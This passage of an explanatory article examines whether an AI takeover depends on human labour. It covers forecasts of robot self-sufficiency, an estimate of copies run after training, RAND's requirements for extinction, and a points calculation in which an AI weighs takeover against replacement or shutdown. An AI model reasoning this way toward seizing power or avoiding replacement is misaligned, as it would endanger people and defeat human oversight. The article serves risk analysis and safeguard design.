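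The argument also depends on the AI wanting to survive. An AI with no long-term goals may not care about destroying itself, although it would also have less reason to seize power. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves, and that a machine might do something similar. An AI could also be wrong about what it can do, much as Claude Opus 5 wrongly reported that it had recovered from slipped LEGO bricks. If it overestimated its ability to run a power grid, its dependence on people would not deter it.

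### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee gave forecasts for self-sufficient AI in a debate published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2026. The table also includes Cotra's estimate, from Planned Obsolescence, that self-sufficiency was possible within five years.

| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within five years? | Possible | No figure given |
| Within ten years? | More likely than not | Unlikely |
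| Within 20 years? | No figure given | Less than 10% |
| Median forecast | Under ten years | 50 years |
| Never? | No figure given | 10–20% |
| Could AI get by with only thousands of people before then? | Plausible | No, probably tens of millions |

Part of the gap comes from how long it takes to build robots. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. Even if factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year, the total wouldn't pass 100 million until year 14 or a billion until year 17. When Cotra asked whether one could extrapolate such a trend once it had begun, Lee said that manufacturing costs would be fairly predictable but repairs would not, and that today's humanoids aren't good enough to count as the start of the trend.

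Cotra also includes a route that Lee finds less likely. AI far more intelligent than people might invent a technology that does the work of robots and is much easier to multiply, such as microscopic machines partly modelled on living cells. Forethought points out that small things tend to reproduce faster than large ones, which is a reason to take this route seriously. Some bacteria double in hours, and fruit flies, which have brains, double in days. But bacteria can't build power stations, and nobody knows how to make tiny machines that could. In an exchange with Cotra, Lee compares the problem with flight. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a real one.

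Lee thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution but could take decades. Cotra finds it hard to call a quick breakthrough very unlikely. Neither can point to much evidence. An AI's ability to do experiments would matter most here, because it would have to develop the technology in a laboratory before relying on it.

### How many people would still be needed

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now do the work that sustains the world's AI systems. She wants someone to map the whole chain of work, count the people in it, and track how the number changes. She wonders whether millions of robots could eventually do most of the physical work, with only a few thousand people filling the gaps, perhaps unskilled workers who wear head cameras and get instructions through earpieces.

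Lee accepts that people could work with cameras and earpieces, but not that a few thousand of them would be enough, because the tasks that robots can't finish are so scattered. Besides the mine in Chile, he lists logging, climbing poles to replace cables, and crawling under buildings to connect cables.

Suppose 20 million people sustain AI today. If machines took over 99% of the work and the industry stayed the same size, 200,000 people would remain. To get down to 2,000, machines would have to do 99.99% of the work, and the last steps are likely to be the hardest. The industry probably won't stay the same size, though. If it grew fifty times larger and people still did 1% to 5% of the work, it would need 10 to 50 million of them. So Lee's expectation that people will keep a small share of most jobs is compatible with his guess of tens of millions of people, but that guess depends heavily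 on the assumed size of the AI population, and a smaller one could need far fewer people.

The distance between sites also sets a minimum number of workers. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four employees working 40 hours each. If the supply chain had 50,000 sites and each needed someone there at all times, it would employ over 200,000 people, even if they rarely had anything to do. Travelling repair crews could replace many of them if repairs could be delayed.

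Cotra considers the number of people AI still relies on more useful than the date of full self-sufficiency. If AI relied on tens of millions of people, a large share of them would have to cooperate with a takeover, knowingly or not. If it relied on a few thousand or a few hundred, a small group of willing or coerced people might be enough. That could happen years before machines did the last 1% of the work. Robot quality would also matter less, as Lee points out in Cotra and Lee, because an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

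Workers' power to stop production depends on how easily they can be replaced, as well as on how many are needed. Thousands of people with knowledge nobody else has can stop production by staying at home. If an AI knows the job and only needs someone to follow its instructions, it can find someone else. Forethought estimates that having AI direct human workers, the first of its three stages of industrial growth, could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would produce about twice as much and better-run organisations about three times as much, and the number of manual workers might double as office workers lost their jobs. More people would then be doing physical work for AI than before, but each would be less able to disrupt production by refusing to work.

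### Control while people still do the work

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI would not have to be more intelligent than people to defeat them. He imagines a system that can do any remote job, like Binder's AGI, and asks how many copies its developer could run. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained it could afterwards run a great many copies. With round figures of 10³⁰ calculations for training and 10¹⁴ a second for each copy, the sum is

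10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 310 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky himself estimates several hundred million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money, buy more computers and find ways to use them more efficiently, until there were billions of copies. He asks people to imagine an equally large and skilled population on another planet that could reach Earth only through the internet. If that population wanted to bring down civilisation, people would still have reason to worry, even though it had no bodies on Earth.

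The comparison shows well that power doesn't require a body, but it explains less about how that power becomes physical. Lee focused on this in a reply to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that an AI could not quietly build an army, even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. Large factories need permits, and officials want to meet whoever is in charge. The factory workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. Military strength also takes natural resources, infrastructure and time, so Lee thinks governments would notice and stop the project long before it threatened the world.

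Karnofsky's answer doesn't require secrecy, because he expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful for profit. Companies would put AI in charge of more and more decisions, vehicles and machines, and armed forces might put it in charge of weapons. Binder likewise expects robots to proliferate once AI can do human cognitive work. Governments would have approved the factories, and the workers would have no reason to be suspicious.

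Lee largely agrees that this would be dangerous, and told a reader that if people put AI in charge of everything, they would be in trouble if it turned against them. He would keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, whereas Karnofsky's readers tend to worry more about the AI's goals. They disagree more about whether people will give AI the bodies it needs than about whether it needs them. Given how much companies already spend on robots and agents, it would be unwise to count on them to refuse.

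#### AI as an employer

AI agents have begun to hire people for physical work on a small scale. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes RentAHuman, a website where agents can pay people for tasks. In February 2026, it had more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one to count pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention detected that supplies were low and paid someone to deliver beer. The number of advertisements doesn't show how many jobs people completed, or how many jobs agents initiated without a person's prompting.

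Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run businesses, has an agent called Luna managing its shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026), so the agent still relies on a company to be the legal employer. Luna began with $100,000 and a three-year lease. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that within two weeks Luna had made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Only three months earlier, Cotra had given running a profitable vending machine as an example of something Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do.

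Luna shows that an AI can get physical work done without a robot, and that people will take a job from an AI if the pay is reliable. It managed its two shop assistants badly, and directing a power company would be far harder. But Luna's limitation was ordinary business judgement, which is likely to improve sooner than robot hands.

### Prevention, delay or a different kind of takeover

For now, AI's dependence on people almost completely rules out a takeover that eliminates everyone. An AI that wanted to survive and understood its situation would not do this while people still ran the power grid. Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, reached a related conclusion after studying how AI might cause human extinction. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Vermeer writes that an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical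 systems that made it possible, get people to help while hiding its actions, and carry on without human support. The team judged that an AI that failed to meet any one of these four requirements would not succeed.

That conclusion applies to extinction, and a takeover could come first. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI with secure control could take as long as it liked to become independent of people. Cotra also considers it plausible that AI could hold power securely while still relying on people for important physical tasks, and warns against delaying safeguards until AI is self-sufficient.

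A simple calculation shows how dependence on people could change an AI's choice. Suppose the AI values its present position, under human control, at 30 points, lasting control at 100 and its own destruction at 0. If getting rid of people would leave it with a 20% chance of keeping itself running, that option is worth 20 points, so it does better to leave things alone. A 50% chance of gaining control while people stayed at work would be worth 50, so dependence would not hold it back. If it expected its developer to replace it soon, its present position might be worth only 10, and even getting rid of people would then be better than waiting, despite its dependence on them.

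The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a point in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. Classic accounts of AI risk often assume that the AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the AI faces much more complicated trade-offs in deciding whether to try. Good security and rival AI systems make a takeover harder. So does the need for human labour, which gives people more chances to notice trouble and refuse to cooperate.

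An AI's dependence on human labour may also affect what happens to people after a takeover. Redwood Research's rough guesses, from notes it describes as low-effort, are that a takeover would carry about a 25% chance of human extinction, and that around 15 of those percentage points come from industrial expansion by AI that no longer has enough reason to spare anyone. It adds that keeping people alive might help an AI retain human allies for a while. But most of the extinction risk it describes would come when machines could already do the work, so dependence would no longer protect people.

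People might be able to deliberately keep AI dependent on human labour. One reader of Understanding AI suggested letting only people on site control repair robots, with perhaps ten robots to each operator. Another replied that inspectors can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection, and suggested restricting robots with humanlike dexterity instead, because they are easier to recognise. Countries that adopted either rule would give up some of the benefits of cheap labour, and countries that ignored it would gain an advantage. Forethought expects rival states to compete for these technologies. A rule limited to power stations, chip factories and weapons would sacrifice fewer of those benefits and still keep AI dependent on people where it matters most, though someone would have to enforce it everywhere.

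### Watching the dependence shrink

Lee would watch humanoid robots, especially their production numbers, their price and how easy they are to repair. He expects specialised machines to keep needing human helpers, so if robotics advanced rapidly but produced few humanoids, he would see that as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra cares less about whether robots are humanoid. She would track the quality of robot hands and the share of tasks that machines do at each stage of AI production. If her forecast is right, she would expect that share to rise noticeably over the next few years.

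Counting people per chip or per unit of electricity could be misleading. If each chip took 90% less human work but factories made 20 times as many chips, the number of people involved would double. A map of the chain should therefore record the total number of people, how long it takes to train a replacement for each one, and how long production would continue if they all stopped working. The last measure is closest to what Cotra calls adequacy in AI production, the point at which machines alone could produce anything at all.

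Strikes and epidemics provide some evidence of what a plant can do with very few staff. But a week is too short for a fair test, because a power station can postpone maintenance and a chip factory can use up its stores, so output may hardly fall until something breaks. Operators could learn more by running one section of a plant without human help for several months, with staff standing by, and recording every intervention. If interventions became rarer each year and required less skill, AI would be getting closer to managing without people, even if the plant still employed as many as before.
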